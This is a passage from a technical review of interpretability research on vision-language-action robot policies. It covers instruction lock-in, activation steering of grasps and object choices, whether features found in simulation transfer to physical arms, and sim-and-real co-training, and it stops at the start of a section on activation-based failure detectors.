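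They also developed a correction that compares the actions a policy predicts with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. On a physical robot, one version raised task success by an average of 17.2%. Such a correction should only help if the instruction had too little influence to begin with, so the result is indirect evidence that the problem exists on hardware too.

### Lock-in on physical arms

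Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Breaking Lock-In*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on one narrow task at a time, for example with demonstrations in which the arm always picked up the right-hand cup. Then they kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to the left-hand cup. They use "lock-in" to mean that the policy continues to do the task it was trained on. They ran four tasks in LIBERO, with 100 demonstrations each, and four on DROID hardware, with 80 each.

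They tried two remedies. One is a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the weights of the visual encoder, θ, near their pretrained values:

loss = imitation loss + λ‖θ − θ_pretrained‖²

The other is guidance while the robot is running. The network computes its corrections once for the old instruction and once for the new one, and then exaggerates the difference:

v = v_old + w(v_new − v_old)

The table shows successes out of 20 with the new instruction. RETAIN is an earlier method that averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones.

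| New instruction | Setting | RETAIN | Guidance only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug of another colour | Simulator | 0 | 9 | 17 | 19 |
| Upper microwave, not lower | Simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Right plate, not left | Simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Blocks in the reverse order | Robot | 6 | 7 | 18 | 19 |
| Apple or carrot, not bread | Robot | 3 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Left cup, not right | Robot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
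| Door with the apple label, not the banana | Robot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In both settings, the penalty alone is nearly enough when the new instruction names a different object, but a change of place requires both remedies. The tasks and weights differed between simulation and the robot, so the numbers can't show whether lock-in is equally severe in both. They are still good evidence for the general claim that a narrowly fine-tuned π0.5 stops following new instructions. The physical evidence is stronger here than for coordinate replay because the failure occurred without anyone interfering with the activations.

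Broader training helps with some instructions. A version of π0.5 trained on the large DROID dataset succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on each of the two robot tasks in which only the objects changed. It succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the cups, about as many as it would by picking a cup at random, and it never opened the right door.

### A damaged encoder or an overruled one?

Huang and colleagues think that fine-tuning damages the visual encoder, so that the network can no longer connect words in the instruction with objects in the image. The penalty's large effect supports this, since adding it to guidance raised success on the food task from 2 to 17 out of 20. Freezing the encoder completely, which prevents any drift, gave only 13, so some adaptation is apparently useful. For instructions about place, protecting the encoder was not enough.

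Grant and colleagues disagree, arguing that the fault lies later, in the action pathway, because their probes can still decode the relevant information with more than 99% accuracy. They cite the same work as physical evidence that π0.5 collapses when objects move, but "collapse" is too strong for the physical trials with moved food, in which RETAIN succeeded in 14 of 20 and the version without the penalty in 9. The probe result doesn't settle the cause either, because a probe may recognise the kind of instruction perfectly in a network that can't find the apple in the picture.

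Zhang and colleagues' masking experiments are better suited to the question. In π0.5, an instruction can reach the action expert by two routes. The image part of the network can use the instruction to locate the named object and pass on that location, or the action expert can use the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in simulated scenes where objects had been moved. By a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the object in 29 of 200 rollouts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and 199 of 200 rollouts still reached the object.

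So this π0.5 could locate the moved object, but the direct route often overrode that information, as Grant and colleagues would expect. π0's attention to the object's name, by contrast, didn't follow the object to its new position, and neither block helped. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in π0 before any fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it must have arisen earlier.

The two explanations may apply to different networks. The π0.5 that Zhang and colleagues examined had learned many LIBERO tasks, while each locked-in policy had learned only one, and training on a single task could well damage the encoder more. The two masks require no retraining, so a laboratory could apply them to a locked-in policy on a real arm. If blocking the direct route sends the gripper to the left-hand cup, the network could still locate that cup, and the action pathway was overriding that information. If the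 arm still goes to the right, the encoder is the more likely cause.

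## Steering speed, grasp and object choice through internal activations

Injecting a full set of recorded activations makes an arm repeat an old movement. Steering is gentler, because the policy still responds to its cameras while the researcher tries to change one aspect of its behaviour, such as the arm's speed or which part of a mug it grips. Several laboratories have steered policies both in simulation and on physical arms. Most of them found new activation directions for the physical arm, so their results show whether steering works on hardware, but not whether a direction found in simulation still works there.

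### Neurons labelled by the words they promote

Häon and colleagues use a method that needs no robot data to find its neurons. Each layer of a VLA's language model contains a feedforward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for input x, and vᵢ is a "value vector" that stays the same for every input. Value vectors lie in the same space as the model's final output, so a researcher can convert each one into token scores, as the model does with its output, and see which tokens the neuron promotes most. In π0-FAST, the top tokens of one neuron include "slow", "slowest" and "calm".

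To steer the policy, the researcher clamps a group of such neurons, holding their activations at a fixed value α whatever the input. This adds (α − fᵢ(x))vᵢ to the output for each clamped neuron and leaves the other neurons unchanged.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. They picked clusters of 10 or 20 neurons whose associated words suggested fast or slow motion and clamped their activations at values from 2 to 20. Gripper displacement was on average 27.73% larger with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot between configurations, with the largest difference at 148.54% and the lowest standardised effect size at −0.09, which is practically zero.

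This comparison doesn't show which clusters were responsible. The same gap could appear if only the "fast" neurons changed the arm's speed, or if only the "slow" ones did.

The physical experiments used π0-FAST on a UR5 arm and compared each cluster of neurons with no intervention. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at three heights, and separately on 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each concept, the researchers clamped six neurons at 10 and ran ten rollouts.

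The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons, like six random neurons, made little difference compared with no steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast.

The physical and simulated results agree where they can be compared, since "fast" exceeded "slow" in both. But the robot results do not support the claim that "fast" neurons speed up an arm, and the LIBERO comparison did not test that claim separately.

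In the physical speed test, the network computed both steered and unsteered actions at each step, but the robot executed only the unsteered ones. This gives a clean comparison of commands computed from identical camera images, but it cannot show what happens once the arm has moved slowly for several seconds and the camera images have changed as a result. In the height test, the robot did execute the steered actions.

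The simulated and real-robot experiments also differed in model, tasks and training data. The training data may have made the real robot unusually easy to steer, because the demonstrations deliberately included low and slow movements that the policy could reproduce. A policy fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations might not have learned to do the task slowly.

### The smallest change that moves a probe's reading

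Buurmeijer and colleagues choose their steering direction with a linear probe and calculate how far to move along it. Suppose the probe's reading is r = Wᵀx + b, and the researcher wants it to stay within a target interval. If r is already inside, the controller does nothing. If r is above the upper bound t, the controller needs a change u such that

Wᵀ(x + u) + b = t, which means Wᵀu = t − r

Many different changes satisfy this equation. Any u consists of a part along W and a part at right angles to W. The second part makes u longer without affecting the reading, so the shortest solution has the form u = cW. Substituting this gives c‖W‖² = t − r, and therefore

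u = (t − r) W / ‖W‖²

If the reading is too low, t is the lower bound instead. For example, suppose W = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (2, 1) and t = 5. The reading is 10, so the controller adds (5 − 10) × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), which gives a reading of 5.

In the VLA, x is an average over all the tokens at one layer, and the controller adds u to every token. Adding a fixed αW would shift every reading by the same amount, leaving some outside the interval. The controller adapts the shift to each reading, which adds only about 1% to the computation time.

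The guarantee covers only the probe's reading, not the commands or movements that follow. The probe may have learned a quantity that correlates with the behaviour but doesn't cause it, in which case changing the reading won't change the behaviour. In π0.5, the action expert also draws on other layers, which may carry conflicting information. Even if the commands change as intended, the arm may not carry them out accurately.

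Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore tested the link between activations and commands separately. In the LIBERO versions of π0 and π0-FAST, larger values of α generally produced larger changes in the intended movement command. The open-or-closed gripper command responded less regularly. The movement commands of π0.5 responded similarly whether it was fine-tuned on LIBERO or on DROID. This supports the claim that probe directions affect commands in networks trained on either simulated or real robot data.

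### Grasps and object choices on DROID hardware

Buurmeijer and colleagues then steered π0.5 while it controlled a simulated or physical arm. The table shows how often the policy did what they preferred. Each figure comes from 100 rollouts in LIBERO or 50 on the physical arm. The "clamped neurons" column gives the results of their test of Häon and colleagues' method.

| Preferred behaviour | Setting | No steering | Changed instruction | Clamped neurons | Probe controller |
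|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by its base, not its top | LIBERO | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grip a full coffee mug by its handle, not its rim | Robot | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | Robot | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | Robot | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller raised the rate of the preferred grasp by 45 percentage points in simulation and 60 on the robot. This is good evidence that steering along a probe's direction can change how an arm grasps an object in both settings. The two effect sizes are not comparable because the objects, weights and starting rates differed. In each setting, about a quarter of the steered rollouts still used the wrong grasp.

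The study tested object choice only on a physical robot, with no simulated version for comparison. Even with 50 correct choices out of 50, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). Buurmeijer and colleagues counted a rollout as successful if the arm handled the chosen object, and did not test the whole blender or oven task. They stress that the method does not guarantee safety.

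The researchers fitted the probes to the 50 rollouts without steering. Only seven of these (14%) ended with the arm holding the mug by its handle. The probe therefore learned from very few examples of that grasp, which is encouraging for laboratories with little physical data. But the policy must already show the preferred behaviour occasionally, because a probe cannot learn to recognise a grasp that never occurs.

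A third experiment, run only in LIBERO, tested control over how high the arm lifts an object. With the controller, the arm stayed below a 10 cm maximum or above a 20 cm minimum much more often, and the policy still completed most tasks. Clamping neurons kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never raised it above 20 cm. On the UR5, "low" neurons also worked and "high" ones did not, but the similarity is only suggestive because the models differed and a 20 cm lift may simply be hard to achieve.

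### When clamped neurons had the opposite effect

In the grasping tests, clamping neurons reduced use of the preferred grasp from 28% to 3% in simulation but increased it from 14% to 38% on the robot. Both changes are at least 2.8 times their standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The bottle and the mug require different grasps, the two policies had different weights, and the neurons were presumably linked to different words. Any of these differences could have reversed the effect, so the results do not establish that the simulator predicts the wrong direction for this method.

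Even among physical robots, the effect of steering seems to depend heavily on the task. On the same DROID hardware, clamping neurons raised the preferred choice by 12 points in the blender task and by 46 in the oven task.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the method on another robot in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They fine-tuned π0.5 to move one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot towards red or yellow chips. They then gave the instruction "Approach the chips" and clamped six neurons linked to words for red, six linked to words for yellow, or six random ones. They ran ten rollouts for each set. Clamping the colour neurons did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and the results overlapped with those from clamping random neurons.

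Jin and colleagues found that naming the colour in the instruction worked better than clamping neurons, whereas Häon and colleagues found that adding words such as "slow" had less effect than steering. The training data may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues' policy was trained on instructions that named the colours, but Häon and colleagues' was not trained on any about speed or height.

Results vary so much between physical tasks that a reversal between one simulated task and one physical task may have nothing to do with the simulator. The bottle result still refutes the general claim that clamping neurons associated with suitable words moves behaviour in the intended direction.

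To find out whether the simulator affects the results, a laboratory would have to run the mug task in simulation and on a real robot with the same weights and the same clamped neurons. It should also clamp random neurons as a control, which Buurmeijer and colleagues did not do in their comparison.

### Sparse features on physical arms

Jin and colleagues mainly steered with sparse autoencoders. They scaled one feature's activity and added the resulting change to the original activation, which preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In two LIBERO tasks, multiplying a feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm higher on average, and every rollout succeeded. One of the two features came from a random sample, so they could find a useful feature without their ranking method.

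Stronger changes often ruined performance. Switching off a single highly ranked feature in the action expert usually reduced the success rate in LIBERO from about 96% to almost zero, and sometimes made the arm unstable. Jin and colleagues treated this simulated result as a safety warning, so they limited steering strength on the physical arm and, sensibly, did not try to reproduce the collapse there.

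The researchers trained new autoencoders on physical rollouts for the robot. Suppressing selected features in the action expert's last layer made the gripper stay farther from the requested chips, while the effects at earlier layers were noisier. These features affected how well the arm followed its instruction but did not give reliable control over which colour it approached. The simulated and physical experiments used the same method, but the first measured lifting and the second measured distance from a target, so they do not support the same specific claim about behaviour.

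*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether fitted features still work in a new situation. It introduces block-sparse featurizers to VLAs. The featurizers resemble sparse autoencoders but give each feature several coordinates (three in the steering experiments), so one feature can represent something like a position in space. The researchers fitted them to activations that the VLA MolmoAct2 produced from DROID recordings.

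They then searched for a small set of features that would redirect the arm from the requested object to another one. For example, changing the features might make the policy reach for an apple when asked for a banana. They selected the features using two mirrored layouts of the objects, then used the same features unchanged in new scenes with a longer instruction that also asked the robot to put the object in a basket.

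In what appear to be physical trials, the arm reached for the substituted object in all 60 rollouts and put it in the basket in 56. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, the figures were 53 and 45. Fitted features can therefore still work when the scene and instruction change, provided the policy's weights stay the same. Because the features came from recordings of physical robots, the result doesn't show whether features fitted to rendered images would work as well.

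### Steering towards success

The methods above target a behaviour that the researcher has named in advance. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, instead steer towards the activations that accompany success. They collect successful and failed rollouts and calculate a matrix for each group, called a conceptor:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R describes how the activations vary within the group, I is the identity matrix, and a controls how selective the conceptor is. The conceptor multiplies the activation along a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + a⁻²), which is close to 1 if the variance is large and close to 0 if it is small. COAST combines the two conceptors to favour directions that vary a lot in successful rollouts but little in failed ones.

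Suppose the success conceptor keeps 0.9 of one direction and the failure conceptor keeps 0.1 of it. The combined value is 1/(1/0.9 + 1/(1 − 0.1) − 1) = 0.82. If both conceptors keep 0.9 of a second direction, its combined value is only 0.10. COAST then blends the combined filter with the original activation, which weakens the second direction without removing it.

Steering raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on a DROID robot, where Miao and colleagues ran 15 trials for each of three tasks. The larger gain on the robot does not mean that steering works better on hardware, because gains were largest where the policy was weakest without steering. For MetaWorld and LIBERO, the researchers chose partly trained policies because fully trained ones rarely failed. The result supports the claim that activations from successes and failures can improve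 a policy in both settings. Miao and colleagues also report that some fitted conceptors improved success on other tasks without refitting, if those tasks failed in similar ways.

Researchers can also use internal activations to decide which parts of a model to retrain. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, used 20 physical demonstrations per task to find the attention heads whose activations best predicted the right action. They then fine-tuned only those heads' query weights and the associated feedforward layers. On a Franka arm, this version of π0.5 beat broader fine-tuning on four of five tasks, for example by 80% to 65% at putting a cube in a bowl. With 40 trials per task, the difference on any one task is uncertain. The method doesn't edit activations while the robot is running. The main experiments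 were all physical, so they show that analyzing activations can be useful on hardware, but they don't test whether a finding from simulation holds there.

### Has anyone reused a simulated direction?

For each study that steered a physical robot, the table shows where the neurons, directions or features came from.

| Study | Robot task | Source of the neurons, directions or features |
|---|---|---|
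| Häon and colleagues | Moving toys with a UR5 | Weights of the policies fine-tuned for that robot |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Grasping and choosing objects on DROID hardware | Physical rollouts |
| Jin and colleagues | Approaching coloured chips with ALOHA | Physical rollouts for the sparse features, and the fine-tuned weights for the clamped neurons |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* | Redirecting an arm to another object | Recordings of physical robots |
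| Miao and colleagues | Three tasks on DROID hardware | Successful and failed rollouts, with no clear case of reuse from simulation |

None of these studies clearly took a direction fitted to simulated rollouts and used it unchanged on a physical arm. The one clear case comes from navigation. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied models that guide a robot through a building according to written instructions. They subtracted the average activation in examples of unwanted behaviour from the average in examples of wanted behaviour:

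d = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Researchers computed a steering vector in simulation, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations on a real robot without retraining the model. This helped the robot recover from navigation failures in surroundings unlike those in the model's training data.

This result is encouraging, but it may not extend to manipulation. The navigation models choose between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping, so a steering vector can help by changing which move they choose. Gripping a mug by its handle requires a much more precise change, because an error of a centimetre or two could make the arm miss.

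Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller is also harder to reuse than the method of adding a fixed αW, because it needs an accurate probe reading as well as a direction that still has the right effect. Suppose a probe fitted to rendered images overestimates lift heights by 3 cm on photographs. A controller with a 10 cm limit would then hold the arm to about 7 cm, even if the direction were perfect. A laboratory might be able to correct this by re-estimating only the offset b from a few physical rollouts.

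The experiment needs a policy that runs with identical weights in simulation and on hardware, as π0 did in REALM. Researchers could fit one probe to its simulated rollouts and another to its physical ones, then steer the real arm with each probe and with a random direction of the same size. If both probes work equally well, the simulated direction transfers. If the simulated probe works only after researchers re-estimate b, the direction transfers but its calibration does not. If only the physical probe works, researchers can still steer the robot, but they have to find the direction from physical rollouts.

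## What networks encode after training on simulated and on real data

A steering direction fitted in simulation can work on a robot only if the network encodes the relevant quantity in much the same way for photographs as for rendered images. Some researchers have compared networks trained on simulated demonstrations with networks trained on physical ones. Others have trained one network on both, but such a network may learn to treat simulated and real scenes differently.

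### General and memorized features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, compared two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and classified the resulting features as general or memorized. A general feature responds to the same kind of event, such as the gripper closing on an object, in many episodes. A memorized feature responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow version of a task.

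With about 2,000 features per layer, sorting by hand was impractical, so they calculated four statistics for each feature:

- Episode coverage (c) is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active.
- Onset count (o) is the number of times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Activation strength (a) is its peak value in each of those episodes, averaged.
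- Run length (ℓ) is how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode.

A general feature for grasping should switch on briefly in many episodes, and twice in an episode whose task requires two grasps. A memorized feature tends to stay on for much of a few similar episodes.

For each dataset, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand, 15 of each kind, and fitted a logistic regression to them:

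LIBERO: P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ)

DROID: P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04ℓ)

Each classifier was tested by leaving out one labelled feature at a time and predicting its label from the rest. The LIBERO classifier got all 30 right, and the DROID classifier got 29 right. Accuracy on other features is probably lower, because the labelled set excluded ambiguous cases.

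The table gives the results for four layers of π0.5's vision-language part and five layers of OpenVLA.

| Network | Fine-tuning data | Features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.37% |
| π0.5 | DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.19% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.55% |

General features were about four times as common in π0.5 after training on DROID, a real-robot dataset, as after training on LIBERO, a simulated one. But DROID is also far more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real data. The analysis covered 1,545 DROID tasks, typically with one or two episodes each. It covered only 40 of LIBERO's 130 tasks, with about 42 episodes each, set in about 20 visual environments. Swann and colleagues attribute the difference in features to the size and diversity of the data. If they are right, a varied simulated dataset would also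 produce more general features, and a repetitive real one would produce fewer.

The two percentages also come from different formulas. One LIBERO feature is active only at the start of an episode, when the arm is in its home position. Swann and colleagues consider it general because it appears in 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task. But it switches on only once per episode, and the LIBERO formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being general. The DROID formula would give 0.64 for the same four statistics. Using different formulas may be justified, since high coverage is easier to reach in a dataset with few tasks. Even so, some of the gap between 97% and 89% may come from the formulas rather than the networks.

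The classifier makes mistakes on DROID too. Because lids are rare in the dataset, it counted a feature for grasping lids as memorized, although the feature responds to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in many scenes. Swann and colleagues think they have undercounted general features, especially in DROID. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) keeps the four statistics and adds three more. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring features against events in the rollouts, such as a grasp.

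### Features with the same function

Some features in one version of π0.5 seem to have counterparts in the other, although the proportions are uncertain. In the LIBERO version, feature 1129 is active when the gripper grasps or places an object. Feature 399 in the DROID version behaves much the same way, but its activation starts and stops less cleanly. As in Trott's language models, the features correspond by function rather than position.

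Swann and colleagues steered the LIBERO version while it controlled a simulated arm. Strengthening a feature that is normally active just before a grasp made the arm hover above the object without picking it up. Strengthening one for carrying objects made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. The March 2026 version of the paper reports no trials on a physical arm. Buurmeijer and colleagues cite a later conference version that they say also steers by removing features, but they mention no hardware trials either.

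*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives more specific evidence of similar encoding by examining how activations change as one physical quantity varies. In MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation, the activations encode distance to the target in two nearly perpendicular sets of directions, one for the last 15 cm and the other for 15 to 70 cm. Erasing 32 long-range directions reduced the long-range probe's R² from 0.84 to almost zero but left the short-range probe's at 0.71. As the wrist rotates, the activations trace an open arc instead of a circle, because the joint cannot turn all the way round.

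The same patterns appeared in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 on real DROID recordings. This is good evidence that the patterns are not artefacts of rendered images, particularly since both the networks and the data differ. The match also makes sense if the patterns come from the task, because real arms have joint limits too and need more precision near an object. However, recordings cannot show whether changing these activations would move a physical arm as expected.

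### Requested objects that the network encodes but the arm ignores

Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 can encode an instruction without following it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using the same procedure in simulation and on real robots. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. The table shows how often the policy completed the task with each object.

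| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| π0.5 | Six real scenes | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Six real scenes | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The failure was about equally severe in both settings. Linear probes still identified the requested object accurately from the activations. After fine-tuning, the activations were grouped more by scene and less by object, which fits a policy that infers its task from the scene.

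This is some of the best evidence that a finding about a policy's internals holds on hardware, because the behavioural test was the same and two different policies gave similar results. But the policies were fine-tuned on scenes that each had a usual task, so the results don't show that a policy with more varied training would ignore its instructions.

### Reading positions and movements

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested how well linear probes can read a robot's state and next action from a VLA's activations. The state includes the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action is the movement recorded in the dataset. They fitted separate probes for LIBERO and DROID in three models from the π family and scored each probe by R², the share of the variation it explains.

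The probes predicted state about equally well on LIBERO and DROID. Across all the models, R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for orientation. For actions, R² was about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO, a larger gap than any difference between model designs.

The result for state is less informative than it looks because some of the models receive the robot's position readings as input. In those models, a probe may be recovering the readings themselves rather than information the network extracted from the images.

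Buurmeijer and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in action readability. One is that the LIBERO policies have learned a rigid mapping from state to action, while policies trained on varied human demonstrations represent actions in a more complex way. People recorded LIBERO's demonstrations by remote control, so describing them as scripted, as the paper does, isn't quite right, but they are repetitive enough for the explanation to remain plausible.

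The other explanation is that real action data are noisier. If a probe explains a share q of the predictable variation in the actions, and the noise is unpredictable, then

R² = q × V_signal / (V_signal + V_noise)

where V is variance. Suppose q is 0.9 in both datasets. With no noise, R² is 0.9. If the noise has half the variance of the signal, R² falls to 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, a drop of a third, although the network encodes the actions just as well as before.

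The choice of coordinates may also contribute. According to Swann and colleagues, the LIBERO version of π0.5 outputs gripper movements, while the DROID version outputs joint angles. The probes were used to predict gripper movements in both. Gripper position depends nonlinearly on joint angles, so a linear probe may do worse on a network that works in joint angles.

To test the noise explanation, one could fit the probes to the network's own predicted actions, averaged over several random starts, instead of the recorded human actions. If actions then became as readable on DROID as on LIBERO, noise in the demonstrations would be the likely cause of the gap. If readability on DROID stayed low, the networks probably encode actions differently or in different coordinates.

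### When a probe direction should persist

Separate probes for each dataset cannot show whether a direction found in LIBERO would still work on real images. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some directions to persist better than others.

A linear probe for the present state uses one fixed direction, but a probe for a future state has to take the robot's next movements, u, into account:

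future value = γ(u)ᵀx

The direction γ(u) changes with the planned movements and also depends on the physics that turns them into a result.

Suppose a robot pushes a mug. In the simulator, the mug slides 80% as far as the gripper travels, but on a real table it slides only 50% as far. A probe fitted in simulation predicts that a 10 cm push will move the real mug 8 cm, when it moves 5 cm. The prediction is wrong even if the network encodes the mug's present position perfectly. A direction that encodes a present quantity should therefore carry over to real hardware if the network encodes real and rendered images alike. For a direction that encodes a future quantity, the simulated physics must also match the real physics.

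Jeong and colleagues tested the theory with OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO task involving two mugs. A probe without the planned movements as input predicted the mugs' heights after the next eight actions with R² values of 0.64 and 0.62. Including the movements raised these to 0.95 and 0.96.

The distinction also matters for steering. Moving the activations along the direction that best read the gripper's present height was intended to raise the gripper but lowered it by a median of 4.2 mm. A direction that also took account of how the network turns activations into actions raised it by 9.8 mm. All these experiments were in LIBERO, so the prediction about which directions persist on a robot is still untested.

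### Training one network on both kinds of data

Laboratories often have few physical demonstrations and many simulated ones, so they train a policy on both at once. This is called co-training, and it minimises

loss = w × (loss on real data) + (1 − w) × (loss on simulated data)

where the mixing ratio w sets how much the real data count.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, studied what such a policy learns. For policies that generate actions by removing noise, as π0.5's action expert does, they derived how much the ideal policy relies on each kind of data. In a simplified form, the weight on real data is

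w × p_real / (w × p_real + (1 − w) × p_sim)

Here p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current activations resemble those from the real and the simulated training data, respectively. The table applies the formula to a robot in a real scene, with w = 0.1 and invented values for p_real and p_sim.

| Regime | p_real : p_sim | Weight on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1 : 0 | 100% |
| Partly aligned | 20 : 1 | 69% |
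| Overlapping | 1 : 1 | 10% |

In the disjoint regime, the policy gains nothing from the simulated data. In the overlapping regime, it cannot distinguish simulated scenes from real ones, so the real robot may perform an action learned in simulation. This does harm if the two settings require different actions. A partly aligned policy can learn from simulation where the two settings agree and still adapt where they differ.

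Lei and colleagues then trained policies on three tasks: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. Each task had 50 demonstrations from the target setting and about 3,000 simulated ones. The target was a real robot in some experiments and a second simulator with altered visuals, physics or both in others. They measured alignment by how far the activations from one setting would have to move to match those from the other.

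In most settings, policies with better-aligned activations succeeded more often, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation alone doesn't show that alignment was responsible, because the researchers varied alignment by changing w, which also changes how much each dataset counts. They therefore trained another set of policies, in simulation only, with an extra objective that pushed the activations apart. Average success fell only slightly, from 52% to 47%, but it fell in all three tasks.

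The exception was when only the physics differed, where the correlation could become negative, so that greater alignment went with less success. In this setting, objects looked similar in both simulators but had different masses, friction and sizes. Lei and colleagues think the policy could not easily distinguish between the two sets of physics. They found the same reversal when they deliberately trained policies into the overlapping regime.

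### Telling simulation from reality

Lei and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to tell from the activations which setting an input came from. It was about 100% accurate even when the activations looked well aligned. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result for policies that push a T-shaped block across a table. Probes separated simulated from real inputs with 100% accuracy just after the image encoder and 74% to 93% at the policy's last layer.

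High classifier accuracy near the input is unsurprising, because rendered images look different from photographs. The result at the last layer is more interesting, because the policy could have discarded the difference by then, but it doesn't prove that the policy uses the difference. Lei and colleagues' classifier was almost perfect in every setting, including the physics-only one, where they think the policy had trouble distinguishing the two domains.

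Wei and colleagues provide better evidence that a policy uses what it encodes. They trained one policy on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, then ran it on the real robot and in the simulator. For each action, they looked up the most similar training examples. These came mostly from the setting the policy was running in, even when that was the real robot, which had only a tenth as many demonstrations.

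They also manipulated the cues, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. When the two simulators had different physics, making them look identical lowered the success rate, and adding an explicit label for the simulator restored it. When the physics was the same, making them look identical raised the success rate. So the policies used the difference in appearance, and it helped them when the simulators required different actions.

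Both physics and the source of the demonstrations contributed to the different actions. A planning program produced the simulated demonstrations and a person produced the real ones, so the policy may partly have learned two styles of pushing. A laboratory that combines planned and human demonstrations could create the same split even with a perfect physics engine.

### Could a mechanism work in only one setting?

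If a network encodes which setting it is in, then using identical weights in simulation and on the robot does not guarantee identical mechanisms. In the extreme case, a policy could compute

action = s × f_sim(x) + (1 − s) × f_real(x)

where s is close to 1 for rendered images and close to 0 for photographs. A researcher experimenting in simulation would then learn only about f_sim. A direction that raises the simulated arm might do nothing on the real one, because the part of the network that responds to it would be inactive.

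None of these studies shows that this happens. Wei and colleagues found different actions in the two settings, but a single mechanism could produce them. For example, the policy could plan every push the same way and then push a little harder on the real table. A steering direction for arm height might then work equally well in both settings.

There is also evidence that networks share some computation between simulated and real settings. A policy that Wei and colleagues trained on only 10 real demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 20 trials on the robot, while the best policy that also trained on simulated data succeeded in 14 of 20. The simulated data could not have helped this much if the network had handled the two settings with entirely separate computations.

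With the version of Wei and colleagues' policy that has an explicit label, a researcher could find a steering direction in simulated rollouts, apply it to recorded real images, and measure how much the movement commands change. Repeating this on the same images with the label switched from "real" to "simulated" would show whether the direction's effect depends on the setting. The researcher would need physical rollouts only to find out how the arm responds.

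It is also unclear how far this concern applies to VLAs. Wei et al. and Lei et al. trained small policies from scratch on simulated and real data together. But the π0.5 checkpoint for LIBERO was trained first on data from physical robots and then on simulated demonstrations. It may still process the two separately, or the later training may have overwritten some of what it learned about real scenes.

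## Failure detectors that read a policy's activations

A failure detector monitors a policy while it runs and raises an alarm when the rollout seems likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. Many recent detectors are small models, fitted to the policy's activations, that compute a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. The score or the threshold could stop working when the detector is moved from a simulator to a robot, because activations from rendered images and photographs differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart almost perfectly.

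### How SAFE scores a rollout

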